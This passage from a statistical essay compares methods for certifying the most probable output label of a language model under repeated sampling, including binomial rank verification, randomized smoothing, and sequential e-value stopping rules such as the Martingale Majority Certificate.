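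The alternative is to state the requirement as a difference, so the guarantee applies whenever p1 − p2 is at least some chosen δ. Goldsman gives requirements of this type for comparing success rates, such as the cure rates of several drugs. Alam and Thompson (1972), in *On Selecting the Least Probable Multinomial Event*, use a difference to find the least probable label. Chen (1988), in *An Integrated Formulation for Selecting the Most Probable Multinomial Cell*, notes that ratios don't work for that problem. Two labels with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0002 have a ratio of 2, yet a thousand samples will usually contain neither. The most probable label can't be so rare, because its probability is at least 1/K.

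The basic Hoeffding formula already provides a difference guarantee. Its error bound falls as the margin grows, so replacing the unknown Δ with δ gives enough samples for every margin of δ or more. For δ = 0.2, three labels and α = 0.05, this is again 185 samples. Equal rivals are no longer necessarily the least favourable case. When the error allowance is very small, the hardest probabilities with a margin of 0.2 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, because they make p1 + p2 as large as possible.

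Using a ratio as a substitute for a difference wastes samples. An evaluator who wants to cover every margin of at least 0.2 has to choose θ* = 1.5, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have that margin and that ratio. The sample size then also has to be large enough for the split 0.429, 0.286 and 0.286, which has the same ratio but a margin of 0.143, which the evaluator considers too small to matter. For most evaluations of refusals, a difference is also easier to explain, since it is a share of the model's outputs.

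### Returning more than one label

In 1967, Gupta and Nagel proposed a different response to small margins, a procedure that returns a set of labels that must contain the most probable one with probability at least P*. It keeps the label with the highest count and every label whose count is within a fixed distance of that count. Yang explains in *Some Results in the Theory of Subset Selection Procedures* that this kind of guarantee holds for all possible probabilities and any given sample size, with no indifference zone. The set contains one label if the data are clear and several otherwise.

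Suppose an evaluator takes twenty samples with three possible labels and requires 95% confidence. The rule can then drop any label at least nine votes behind the leader. A threshold of eight would be too low. If two labels each have probability 0.5, a given one falls eight or more votes behind in 5.8% of batches, so a label with very slightly more than half the probability could be dropped more than 5% of the time. With counts of 10, 7 and 3, as for one of Larsen's prompts, the rule keeps all three labels, but with 14, 4 and 2 it keeps only the first.

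A set with one label is a certificate. The procedure can return a single wrong label only if it has dropped the most probable one, which happens with probability at most α whatever the label probabilities are. A larger set amounts to abstention, but it is more informative than "undecided" if it rules out some labels. Small samples rarely narrow the set to one label. In the running example, twenty samples leave "refuse" alone in the set only about 9% of the time.

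Chen combines the two approaches. If the leader is more than c votes ahead of the runner-up, the procedure returns only the leader. Otherwise it returns every label whose count is less than d votes below the runner-up's. A result is correct in the preference zone only if it is the most probable label alone, while in the indifference zone a set containing that label also counts. The experimenter specifies the required probability of a correct result in each zone, then chooses n, c and d to meet both requirements.

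Chen's tables show how these aims conflict when the sample is small. With three labels, fifteen samples, a ratio of 2 and d = 4, raising c from 1 to 3 increases the lowest probability of a correct result in the indifference zone from 63% to 83%. But it reduces the lowest probability in the preference zone from 64% to 41%, because the procedure more often returns several labels when it should return one.

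If both required probabilities are 0.95, Chen's procedure names a single wrong label at most 5% of the time, whatever the label probabilities are, and names the right one at least 95% of the time when the lead is large enough to matter. A useful certificate needs both guarantees. By the normal approximation, three labels with θ* = 2 require about 165 samples. The 1959 procedure needs only 42 because it always names a winner and guarantees nothing when the ratio is below 2.

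### What the guarantee leaves out

Eckman and Henderson mainly object that the indifference-zone guarantee doesn't cover cases inside the zone, where the true difference is smaller than δ. An experimenter doesn't know the true difference and usually can't be sure that it exceeds any particular value. Suppose an evaluator plans for δ = 0.2 and takes 185 samples, but the true probabilities are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. The procedure will name the second label about 38% of the time, and the plan doesn't require the evaluator to report any doubt. Naming a winner this way doesn't certify it, because the error allowance doesn't apply to every set of probabilities.

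The usual reply needs a stronger guarantee than this one. The reply is that the experimenter declared differences below δ unimportant in advance, so naming the label with probability 0.39 is no real mistake. This assumes that the procedure will name one of the labels near the top, which the guarantee doesn't require. Eckman and Henderson show this with a procedure that no one would use in practice. It satisfies the guarantee, but when the two best-looking options are close, it discards both and picks at random from the rest.

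Eckman and Henderson recommend guaranteeing a *good selection*, meaning that the named option is less than δ below the best with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true values are. An evaluator who names the label with the highest count already gets this guarantee from the formula with δ. A label is bad if its probability is at least δ below p1. Applying the argument behind the basic formula to the bad labels alone shows that the chance of naming any of them is at most α, however close the other labels are to the top.

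The same 185 samples therefore give 95% confidence, in both zones, that the named label's probability is less than 0.2 below the highest. With probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, either of the first two labels would meet this condition. Eckman and Henderson acknowledge that a good-selection guarantee doesn't limit how bad the choice may be in the remaining 5% of cases.

Whether a good selection is enough depends on how the evaluator will use the label. If the aim is to predict the model's next output, naming a label with probability 0.39 instead of 0.41 means two more wrong predictions in a hundred. Ramey and Alam's procedure accounts for this kind of loss by penalizing each sample and the gap between the highest probability and that of the chosen label. Every gap adds to the penalty, but small gaps add little, so accepting a good selection is reasonable for this use.

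The case for accepting either of two nearly tied labels is much weaker when the labels lead to different decisions. If refuse has probability 0.41 and comply 0.39, the probabilities differ by only 0.02, but reporting refuse may lead to a different action than reporting comply. An evaluator should then abstain or report both labels.

The reply also holds only if someone has judged smaller differences to be unimportant. Övütmen writes that the budget may help determine θ*, which is sensible planning advice. But an evaluator who chooses θ* = 2.8 because there is money for only twenty runs has not judged whether a ratio of 2 matters. The evaluator can still report what the twenty runs guarantee, but can't dismiss the cases they miss as unimportant. Choosing a very small δ to be safe can waste samples. For three labels, the basic formula requires 18,445 samples at δ = 0.02, even if the evaluator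 would have been content with a difference of 0.2.

Prior knowledge can make the objection less pressing. Eckman and Henderson cite Parnes and Srinivasan, who argued in 1986 that the original guarantee is useful only if the experimenter is almost certain that the difference is large enough, or if large losses are improbable when it isn't. Many prompts may meet the first condition. In Larsen's data, 68% of harmful prompts got the same label on all twenty runs, which suggests large margins. The condition is less likely to hold for prompts found by searching for requests the model only sometimes refuses. Eckman and Henderson warn of a similar problem in simulation studies, where a search for good designs tends to return several with nearly equal performance. Many borderline prompts are likely to fall inside the indifference zone.

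## Testing the observed winner against the runner-up

The observed margin tends to be larger than the true margin, which the planning formula requires, so putting the observed margin into the formula can make a sample look large enough when it isn't. The evaluator picks the winner because it has the highest count, and a label often has the highest count partly through luck. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, call this the winner's curse. For example, a candidate who leads a poll probably has less support than the poll shows.

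Suppose the label probabilities are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. The true margin is 0.02, so in 100 runs the most probable label leads the second most probable by two votes on average. The observed winner, whichever label it is, leads the runner-up by about seven votes on average. An evaluator who used the observed margin of 0.07 to plan a larger study would calculate about 1,500 runs from the basic formula, but the true margin requires 18,445.

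The observed margin is also misleading when used to check whether a sample already collected is large enough. Suppose two labels each have probability 0.5 and the evaluator takes 100 runs. If the evaluator uses the observed margin in the normal approximation, the sample will appear large enough for a 5% error in about 9% of batches, although neither label is more probable. The rate exceeds 5% because either label can get far ahead by luck, and the calculation includes the chance of only one of them doing so.

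Hoeffding's formula happens to remain valid when the observed margin replaces Δ. The resulting rule names a winner only if its lead is at least √(2n ln((K − 1)/α)) votes. It can name a wrong label only if that label leads the most probable one by at least this much. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of the K − 1 wrong labels does so with probability at most α/(K − 1), so the probability of naming a wrong label is at most α. The rule is very strict, however, requiring a lead of 28 votes with three labels, 100 runs and α = 0.05.

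### One binomial test

Hung and Fithian's test is simpler and less demanding. It uses only the counts of the winner and the runner-up, ignoring every other label. If the two labels were equally probable, each sample carrying one of them would be like the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability that these tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. The evaluator certifies the winner if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. Hung and Fithian use the term *rank verification* for the general problem of testing whether an order seen in the data holds in the population.

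The paper's main example is a Quinnipiac University poll of 890 Iowa Republicans from February 2016. Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214 and Marco Rubio 151, and the other ten options each had fewer. If a fair coin is tossed 490 times, once for each Trump or Cruz vote, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 276 to 214 is 0.006. The test therefore certifies, at α = 0.05, that Trump had the most support among Iowa Republicans, assuming the poll was a simple random sample. The paper acknowledges that the pollster had adjusted the raw data. With 13 options and the same percentage lead, the Hoeffding rule would have needed more than 2,200 respondents.

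In twenty runs, one of Larsen's prompts returned its three labels 10, 7 and 3 times. If we treat the runs as independent, the test compares 10 with 7. A fair coin tossed 17 times splits at least that unevenly about 63% of the time, so the p-value is 0.63 and the evaluator abstains. Certifying the most common label from those 17 runs would have required a split of at least 13 to 4.

Suppose 100 runs of a prompt give 50 refusals, 30 partial answers and 20 full answers. The test compares 50 with 30. The chance of 50 or more heads in 80 tosses of a fair coin is 1.6%, and counting both directions gives a p-value of about 0.03. The evaluator can certify refusal as the most probable label at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01. If every run gives the same label, six runs are enough at α = 0.05, because the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031.

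The same calculation gives a lower limit on the size of the lead. The evaluator finds the smallest bias towards the winner that the data do not reject, instead of testing whether the coin is fair. In the Iowa poll, Trump's support was at least 1.075 times that of any other candidate, including Cruz, with 95% confidence. A slightly more complicated version of the method raises this limit to 1.108. For counts of 50, 30 and 20, refuse is at least about 1.04 times as probable as any other label. The observed ratio is 1.67, so the data establish that refuse is ahead but leave the size of its lead very uncertain.

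An evaluator can also continue down the list, comparing the second label with the third and so on, and stop at the first comparison that fails. Hung and Fithian prove that the chance of any false statement in this sequence is still at most α. In Iowa, this procedure certifies the first four places and stops at two candidates tied on 36 votes. In the example with 100 runs, the evaluator can certify only the first place, because partly comply leads comply by 30 to 20, which has a p-value of 0.20.

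### Why the number of labels drops out

The test needs no correction for the number of labels, even though with a hundred labels there are many more ways for a wrong one to come out ahead.

If two labels are equally probable and have m samples between them, the count for either one has the same distribution as the number of heads in m fair coin tosses. But the evaluator tests whether a label is ahead only when it has won, which leaves only the upper half of the possible outcomes. Ignoring ties, that half has probability 1/2, so the chance of a large lead, given that the label won, is twice the ordinary one-sided chance. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives the two-sided one, so an ordinary two-sided test already corrects for the selection.

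The winner must also beat every rival, so every pairwise p-value has to be at most α, and it is enough to check the largest. Hung and Fithian show that the largest is always the one for the runner-up, so a single test against the runner-up covers all the rivals. Their proof uses a property called Schur-concavity, which for label counts means that more sequences of samples produce an even set of counts than an uneven one.

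Finally, the error has to be added up over every wrong label that could have won. The chance of certifying wrong label j is the chance that j wins multiplied by the chance of a certificate given that it has won, and the second factor is at most α. Hence

P(wrong certificate) ≤ α × P(a wrong label wins) ≤ α.

In this test, all the wrong labels share a single error allowance, because only one label can win in any one sample. The union bound behind the planning formula instead divides the allowance among the rivals.

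When there are many labels, the binomial test can certify the leader much more often than older methods. The subset rule of Gupta and Nagel keeps every label whose count is close enough to the leader's, and certifies the leader if no other label is kept. For large n and α = 0.05, it requires a lead of about 1.645√n votes, because it must cover the case where two labels share all the samples. The binomial test requires a lead of about 1.96√(x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are the two highest counts, so its threshold falls when many samples carry other labels. Hung and Fithian consider a poll of 50 people in which one of ten candidates has 30% support and the others split the rest equally. The binomial test certifies the leader about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the subset rule.

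With three labels, the binomial test can lose its advantage, because its threshold is lower only if the top two labels have less than about 70% of the samples, and they always have at least two thirds. If 100 runs split 50, 30 and 20, the top two have 80%, and the subset rule would accept a lead of about 17 votes while the binomial test requires 20. An evaluator may use either rule but has to choose before seeing the counts, since trying both and keeping the favourable result would give a wrong label two chances to be certified.

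### A correction from 2024

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, found two errors in the original paper. The first concerns an optional improvement. Hung and Fithian argued that, because the most probable of K labels wins at least one time in K, an evaluator could raise the level of the test from α to αK/(K − 1), or from 5% to 7.5% for three labels. Sood gives a counterexample for normally distributed data. Its equivalent for labels is two labels with probability 0.5 each and a third that never occurs. A certificate for either of the first two is false, because neither is strictly more probable than the other. For large samples, the ordinary test already issues a false certificate about 5% of the time, so raising its level would push the error rate above 5%.

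The higher level is valid for the weaker claim that the winner is *at least as* probable as every other label. With only two labels, a one-sided test at level α is enough for this claim, without any correction for having picked the winner. To claim that the winner is strictly more probable, the one-sided test has to use α/2. The difference comes from exact ties, where a certificate for either label is always wrong under the strict claim but always right under the weaker one. An evaluator who is sure that there is no exact tie could use the weaker claim, since the two claims are then equivalent. The two-sided test at α is the safer default because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

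The other mistake concerns ties in the counts. Hung and Fithian break ties at random and state that the error rate, given which label won, is at most α. But in a three-way tie a given label wins only a third of the time, and their adjustment for selection doesn't account for this. Sood simulated three groups of four trials each, with a success probability of one half, and found that the error rate given the winner could exceed α. The corrected p-value weights each possible tie correctly.

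With three labels, the evaluator can avoid this problem by using the ordinary binomial test and abstaining on every tie. A wrong label can be certified only if its lead over the true top label has a one-sided p-value of at most α/2. This happens with probability at most α/2 for each of the two wrong labels, so the total probability of certifying a wrong label is at most α. This bound does not require conditioning on which label won. With more than three labels, the same calculation gives a bound above α, so it no longer guarantees the error rate. Ties probably have little effect there, because ties among three or more leading labels are rare in large samples.

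### A correct vote and an issued certificate

The number of samples an evaluator needs depends on whether the goal is for the most probable label to usually come first in the count or for the test to usually certify it. Certification takes many more samples, because the label must lead by more than luck could easily explain.

The table shows both probabilities for the running example, in which refuse has probability 0.5, partly comply 0.3 and comply 0.2. The test uses α = 0.05, and the figures for larger samples come from normal approximations.

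| Runs | Refuse has the highest count | The test certifies refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 8% |
| 58 | 95% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% |
| 215 | over 99.9% | 90% |

At 58 runs the vote is right 95% of the time, yet the evaluator has to abstain in about two thirds of batches. This is because the evaluator sees only the counts and would need the true probabilities to know that the vote is this reliable. With 27 refusals and 19 partial answers, for example, the evaluator can't rule out a tie, since two equally probable labels would often produce a split like that.

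A simple formula gives the number of runs for a 90% chance of a certificate:

n ≈ (1.96√(p1 + p2) + 1.28σ)² / Δ²,

where σ² = p1 + p2 − Δ² as before. The first term is the lead that the test requires, and the second is a reserve against an unlucky sample. For the running example the result is 206. The exact binomial test needs slightly more, about 215, because counts are whole numbers and the test can't use up its whole error allowance. When the margin is small, the formula is close to 10.5(p1 + p2)/Δ². The corresponding number for a vote that is right 95% of the time is 2.7(p1 + p2)/Δ², so a dependable certificate costs roughly four times as many samples as a dependable vote.

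An evaluator can also use this formula to plan the number of runs, with δ as the smallest margin worth detecting. For three labels and δ = 0.2, the hardest case is again probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which needs about 270 runs. The test is then wrong at most 5% of the time whatever the true probabilities are, and it names the right label about 90% of the time if the margin is at least 0.2. Halving δ to 0.1 raises the number of runs to about 1,070. If the true margin is smaller than δ, the test usually abstains, whereas the 1959 procedure would still name a label.

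All of these guarantees assume that the evaluator fixed n in advance and runs the test once. An evaluator who gets 10, 7 and 3 can't keep adding runs and repeating the test until the p-value falls below 0.05, because each repeat gives a wrong label another chance to pass.

### What an abstention leaves to report

An abstention means the data are compatible with a tie or with another label being in front, but it is not evidence of a tie. In the running example, the test abstains about 92% of the time with twenty runs, even though the margin is 0.2. The abstention rate depends on the number of runs as much as on the model, so a report of "undecided" should include the counts and n.

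The counts often support a partial conclusion. Suppose 100 runs give 45 refusals, 40 partial answers and 15 full answers. The split of 45 to 40 has a p-value of about 0.66, so the evaluator can't name a winner, but comply is very unlikely to be the most probable label. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, gives a rule for reporting this. For large samples, it keeps every label whose observed share is within

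2z√(q(1 − q)/n)

of the highest share, q, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In this case the allowed gap is 0.195, so the set contains refuse and partly comply but not comply. For the counts 50, 30 and 20 the allowed gap is 0.196, just below the observed gap of 0.2, and only refuse remains.

Painsky wrote the rule to find which of many machine-learning algorithms is most likely to come first on a new dataset. The mathematics is the same if each algorithm is treated as a label and each dataset's winner as a sample. If two labels would lead to the same decision, a set containing both may be enough for the evaluator.

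### Randomized smoothing, a working example

Researchers in computer vision have used certificates of this kind since 2019. An attacker can change an image classifier's answer by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing defends against this by running the classifier on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returning the class that is most probable under the noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight guarantee of how large an alteration this existing defence withstands. Researchers cannot calculate the most probable class exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from samples.

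The PREDICT procedure is the test described above. It counts the classes over n noisy copies of an image, applies the two-sided binomial test to the top two, and returns the winner or abstains. The error allowance was 0.001, much stricter than the usual 0.05. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The images in that last 1% were too close to a tie for 10,000 copies to separate the top two classes.

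Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter the image can exploit the abstentions by pushing two classes close to a probability of one half each. PREDICT will then abstain most of the time, although the certificate stays valid. Someone who writes prompts for a language model could presumably do the same by looking for requests on the border of what the model will answer.

A second procedure, CERTIFY, uses 100 noisy copies to pick a class, then discards them and draws 100,000 new ones to estimate how probable that class is. Since the new samples played no part in choosing the class, the estimate has no winner's curse and a one-sided confidence limit is enough. An evaluator could split the data the same way, but testing on fewer samples would usually lose more power than the one-sided test gains. In the running example with 100 runs, using 20 to pick a label and 80 for a one-sided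 test certifies "refuse" about half the time, compared with 56% for the two-sided test on all 100.

CERTIFY also requires more than a plurality. It abstains unless the lower limit on the class's probability is above one half, so it would almost never certify refuse in the running example, where the probability is exactly 0.5. The condition is stricter because CERTIFY also calculates how far an attacker could alter the image without changing the answer. That distance is the noise strength σ times a function of the class probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

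Using 100,000 samples became customary in this field because of the need to certify a distance. If all n copies get the same class, the lower limit on its probability is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, this is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000, and certifying a distance of 4σ takes roughly the larger number. Naming the class takes far fewer copies, since eleven unanimous ones are enough for PREDICT to return it at the same error allowance. An evaluator who only wants to know which label a model gives most often therefore has no reason to default to 100,000 samples.

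CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the hardware of the time, while PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the k most probable classes in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, keeping the same defaults of 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. Their version of PREDICT compares each class in the ranking with the next one down and abstains if any of the k comparisons fails.

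Later work questioned fixing the number of samples in advance. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) samples in stages to test whether a chosen distance can be certified. After each stage, the procedure certifies the distance, gives up because success looks unlikely, or moves on to a much larger batch. It abstains if the last stage is inconclusive. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) objects that fixing α and n does not control the rate of the other error, failing to certify something true. That rate is needlessly small when the true probability is far from the threshold. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the test is whether it exceeds 0.4, even 1,000 samples give the wrong answer only about twice in a billion.

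Voráček instead updates the confidence limits as samples arrive, while keeping the total error within α, and stops once the answer is clear. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the better of two such methods needed about 530 to 2,170 samples per image on average, depending on the distance, compared with about 1,980 to 4,620 for the staged scheme. Most images were easy, but the fixed scheme had used 100,000 samples on every image.

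## Sampling until the winner is clear

Sampling a prompt until one label is clearly ahead saves runs on easy prompts, but repeating the binomial test after every run makes false certificates more common. Suppose a model gives two labels with probability 0.5 each, so any certificate is false. A single test after twenty runs at α = 0.05 produces a certificate in 4.1% of batches. If the evaluator tests after every run and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, this rises to 10.7%. Six identical labels in a row pass the test at the sixth run, which happens 3.1% of the time. A split of 8 to 1 passes at the ninth, which adds 2.3%, and there are four more chances by the twentieth run. Without a limit on the number of runs, a false certificate is certain, because the gap between the counts of two equally probable labels eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

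Jain and colleagues explain that the traditional fix is to divide the error allowance among all the possible stopping times. If the shares shrink in proportion to 1/n², the test at run 100 gets an allowance of only 0.000003. Dividing the allowance this way keeps the total error within 0.05, but someone has to decide how quickly the shares shrink, and that choice affects how long sampling takes.

### Betting against a tie

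A newer approach treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the evaluator wants to establish that refuse is more probable than partly comply, and has picked these two labels before sampling. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each run, stakes a fraction λ of it on refuse. A refusal multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, a partial answer multiplies it by 1 − λ, and full compliance leaves it unchanged. The expected multiplier is

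1 + λ(probability of refuse − probability of partly comply).

If refuse is no more probable than partly comply, this is at most 1, and the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Large wealth is therefore evidence that refuse is more probable.

Statisticians call the wealth an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines an e-process as a sequence of such values that keeps this property at any stopping time the experimenter chooses. An ordinary p-value, by contrast, requires a sample size fixed in advance.

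Ville's inequality turns the property into a stopping rule. If the hypothesis is true,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. The average final wealth can't exceed 1, so the gambler can end with 20 at most one time in twenty. This bound covers the whole sequence of runs. For α = 0.05, the evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

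The table follows five runs with λ = 0.25.

| Run | Label | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Partly comply | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Refuse | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | Comply | 1 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Refuse | 1.25 | 1.46 |

The order of the labels doesn't affect the result when the stake is constant. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) points out that the wealth after R refusals and P partial answers is (1 + λ)^R × (1 − λ)^P. For 50 refusals and 30 partial answers with λ = 0.25, this is 12.5, which is short of 20. The same counts are enough for the binomial test with a fixed sample, because a test that can be stopped at any time requires stronger evidence.

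A gambler who stakes half the wealth each time reaches 20 after eight refusals in a row, while one who stakes a quarter needs fourteen. But in the running example, where refuse has probability 0.5 and partly comply 0.3, staking half tends to shrink the wealth in the long run, even though refuse is more probable, because a loss halves the wealth and a win raises it by only half. The stake with the fastest long-run growth is (p1 − p2)/(p1 + p2), which is 0.25 here.

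The evaluator doesn't know the margin and so can't calculate the best stake in advance, but can adjust the stake as the data arrive. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025), which applies the method to clinical trials, proves that the guarantee holds under any such adjustment if the gambler sets each bet using only past data. Ota and colleagues instead divide the initial wealth among several stakes and add up the results. The winnings from the stake that suits the data soon dominate the total.

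### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan built the *Martingale Majority Certificate* from two such bets. A martingale is a process like the wealth in a fair game, whose expected next value equals its current value. Before each run, the procedure notes which label leads the count so far and which is second. It then updates two separate wealths, both of which start at 1:

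- In the first bet, the leader plays against the runner-up. The wealth rises if the new sample carries the leader's label, falls if it carries the runner-up's and otherwise stays the same.
- In the second, the leader plays against all the remaining labels combined, and a sample for the runner-up changes nothing.

The procedure stops and returns the leader when both wealths are at least 1/α. If it reaches the budget first, it abstains. It combines the minor labels so that it doesn't have to track dozens of them separately. This works because a label more probable than all of them together must be more probable than each one.

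The approximate number of runs follows from the growth of the first wealth. When the margin is small and the stake is the best one, each run adds about Δ²/(2(p1 + p2)) to the logarithm of the wealth on average. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so

n ≈ 2(p1 + p2) ln(1/α)/Δ².

At α = 0.05 the formula gives about 120 runs for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but about 2,040 for 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The paper's formula for the second bet gives only 47 and 40 runs, so in both cases the runner-up determines how long sampling takes. These run counts are too low because the formulas assume the gambler uses nearly the best stake from the start.

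Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the procedure on the MATH-500 mathematics problems with budgets of 10, 50 and 100 runs per problem. They also tested models after further training that rewarded them for a clear gap between the two most common answers. The table gives the average number of runs per problem at α = 0.1.

| Model | Budget 10 | Budget 50 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.7 | 39.3 | 74.9 |
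| Same, after further training | 9.4 | 37.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.9 | 45.6 | 86.5 |
| Same, after further training | 9.4 | 34.1 | 61.2 |

Before the further training, stopping early saved at most 25% of the runs, though the paper describes the savings as substantial. For the 7B model at that stage, raising the budget from 50 to 100 added 35.6 runs per problem, or 71% of the extra 50. So on average, about 71% of problems still had no certificate between run 50 and run 100. The same calculation for runs 10 to 50 gives 74%. About a quarter of the problems seem to have stopped early, and most of the others used the whole budget. Even raising the error allowance to 0.4 reduced the average only from 74.9 runs per problem to 73.1.

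The small margins of hard problems explain some of this, but the second bet probably contributes. Suppose the leading answer has probability 0.3, the runner-up has 0.1, and sixty rare wrong answers share the other 0.6. The margin of 0.2 is wide, but the leader is less probable than the rare answers combined, so the wealth from the second bet tends to shrink and the procedure almost never stops. Ota and colleagues tested this weakness on a simulated distribution meant to resemble a language model's answers. The Martingale Majority Certificate identified a winner in at most 0.2% of trials, even with 2,048 samples, while their own method, CITE, did so within 512 samples in 93% of trials. CITE tests a label chosen in advance against each rival separately and also limits how probable any label that hasn't appeared yet could be.

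This weakness doesn't arise with three labels, because only one label remains after the leader and the runner-up. For more than three labels, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe a general version that tests the leader separately against several rivals and combines only the remaining labels.

### When the leader changes

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's theorem is narrower than their claim that the label named at stopping is wrong with probability at most α. For the first bet, the theorem shows that the wealth reaches 1/α with probability at most α if the current leader is no more probable than the current runner-up *at every round*.

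Suppose the probabilities are 0.41 for refuse, 0.39 for partly comply and 0.20 for comply. The hypothesis is false in every round that begins with refuse in the lead. Refuse eventually takes the lead for good, so the hypothesis can't hold in every round of an endless sequence. The same is true whenever one label is more probable than all the others. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the chance that the procedure stops with partly comply in the lead, which is the error an evaluator cares about.

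The danger is that wealth built up while "refuse" leads carries over to "partly comply" when the lead changes. The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't rule this out. It shows only that the expected multiplier in a single round is at most 1 if the leader is no more probable than its rival. It doesn't cover rounds in which the leader is the more probable label, where the wealth grows on average.

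With only two labels and a constant stake, a new leader inherits no profit from the old one. When partly comply draws level with refuse, the two labels have equal counts, and each pair of one win and one loss has multiplied the wealth by (1 + λ)(1 − λ), which is less than 1. Any profit is therefore gone before the lead changes. The wealth from betting on a wrong leader is never larger than that of a gambler who bet on the same label from the start, and Ville's inequality applies to that gambler.

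This argument fails when there is a third label. Suppose the counts are 10, 7 and 7, and the procedure treats the second label as the runner-up. If the next sample goes to the third label, the counts become 10, 7 and 8. The leader's margin over second place shrinks from three votes to two, but the first wealth doesn't change because that bet involves only the first two labels. The second wealth falls instead. After a few such changes, neither wealth fully records the leader's contest with any one rival. The argument also assumes a constant stake, but the procedure adjusts its stake as samples arrive.

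None of this proves that the error rate exceeds α in practice. In simulations with a nominal α of 0.05, Ota and colleagues found that the Martingale Majority Certificate gave false certificates in at most 1.4% of trials. But simulations of a few distributions don't guarantee the error rate for all of them. Ota and colleagues limit their theorem to a label chosen before sampling, and write that certifying whichever label is in front would require a further correction.

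One of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's three ways of setting the stake has a more serious problem. It recalculates the entire wealth after each run using the latest stake, which amounts to changing earlier bets after their outcomes are known. This version was the fastest to stop in their simulations with 26 labels.

To see the effect in two runs, suppose two labels each have probability 0.5, and the procedure smooths its estimates by adding one imaginary sample to each count. The wealth is practically 1 after the first run. If that run favoured the leader, the leader's estimated share is now 2/3, so a win multiplies the wealth by 4/3 and a loss by 2/3. The version that recalculates past bets, unlike the other two, applies these multipliers to both runs. This gives 16/9 after a second win and 8/9 after a loss, an average of 4/3. If the first run went against the leader, the wealth stays at about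 1. The overall average is therefore about 1.17, which is impossible in a fair game, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. At α = 0.05, this version accepts a lead of roughly 2.45√n votes. That threshold is higher than the repeated binomial test's 1.96√n but also grows with √n.

An evaluator can avoid the problem of changing leaders by choosing a candidate label from separate runs. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) fixes its candidate answer with a pilot sample, although it mainly studies what such tests control when the samples are correlated. The evaluator can then bet on the candidate against each rival separately and certify it when the wealth from every bet reaches 1/α. However, the pilot sample may favor the wrong label. In the running example, refuse leads after twenty pilot runs only 79% of the time, and after a wrong choice the evaluator will almost always abstain.

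### A separate comparison for each pair

PPR-1v1 ("prior-posterior ratio, one versus one"), the stopping rule of Jain and colleagues, needs no pilot. It compares each pair of labels separately, so evidence for one label is never counted as evidence for another.

For a single pair, the rule considers the first label's share of the samples that carry either label. It starts with a uniform belief, in which every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each relevant sample. If the two labels have appeared a and b times, the density of the belief at a share of one half is

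(a + b + 1) × C(a + b, a) / 2^(a + b),

where C(a + b, a) is the number of ways to choose which of the a + b samples carry the first label. The density starts at 1, and its inverse is the wealth of a gambler who spreads the initial stake evenly over all possible shares. When the density falls to the error allowance for the pair, the rule concludes that the label with the higher count is the more probable of the two.

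The paper calls the range of shares that the data have not yet ruled out a *confidence sequence*. The procedure recalculates this range after every sample, and the range contains the true share at all times with probability at least 1 minus the error allowance. The comparison ends once 1/2 falls outside the range. The procedure uses the uniform belief only to choose bets, and the guarantee holds whatever the true share is.

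With K labels, PPR-1v1 allows each pairwise test an error probability of α/(K − 1). It can return a wrong label only if that label wins its comparison with the most probable one, so the union bound keeps the total error probability within α, however often the lead changes. As with the binomial test, the evaluator needs to compare only the leader and the runner-up after each run.

For three labels and α = 0.05, the density has to fall to 0.025. Nine identical labels are enough if they are the first nine samples, since 10/2⁹ is 0.0195. The binomial test with a fixed sample needs six. If 100 runs give 50 refusals, 30 partial answers and 20 full answers, the density is 0.59, and the evaluator has to keep sampling. If the top two labels still had 80 samples between them, PPR-1v1 would require a split of 55 to 25, which is a lead of 30 votes, compared with 20 for the binomial test.

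Jain and colleagues measure their rule against a lower bound from Shah and colleagues. Any rule that always stops and names the right label with probability at least 1 − α must use at least

ln(1/(2.4α)) / D

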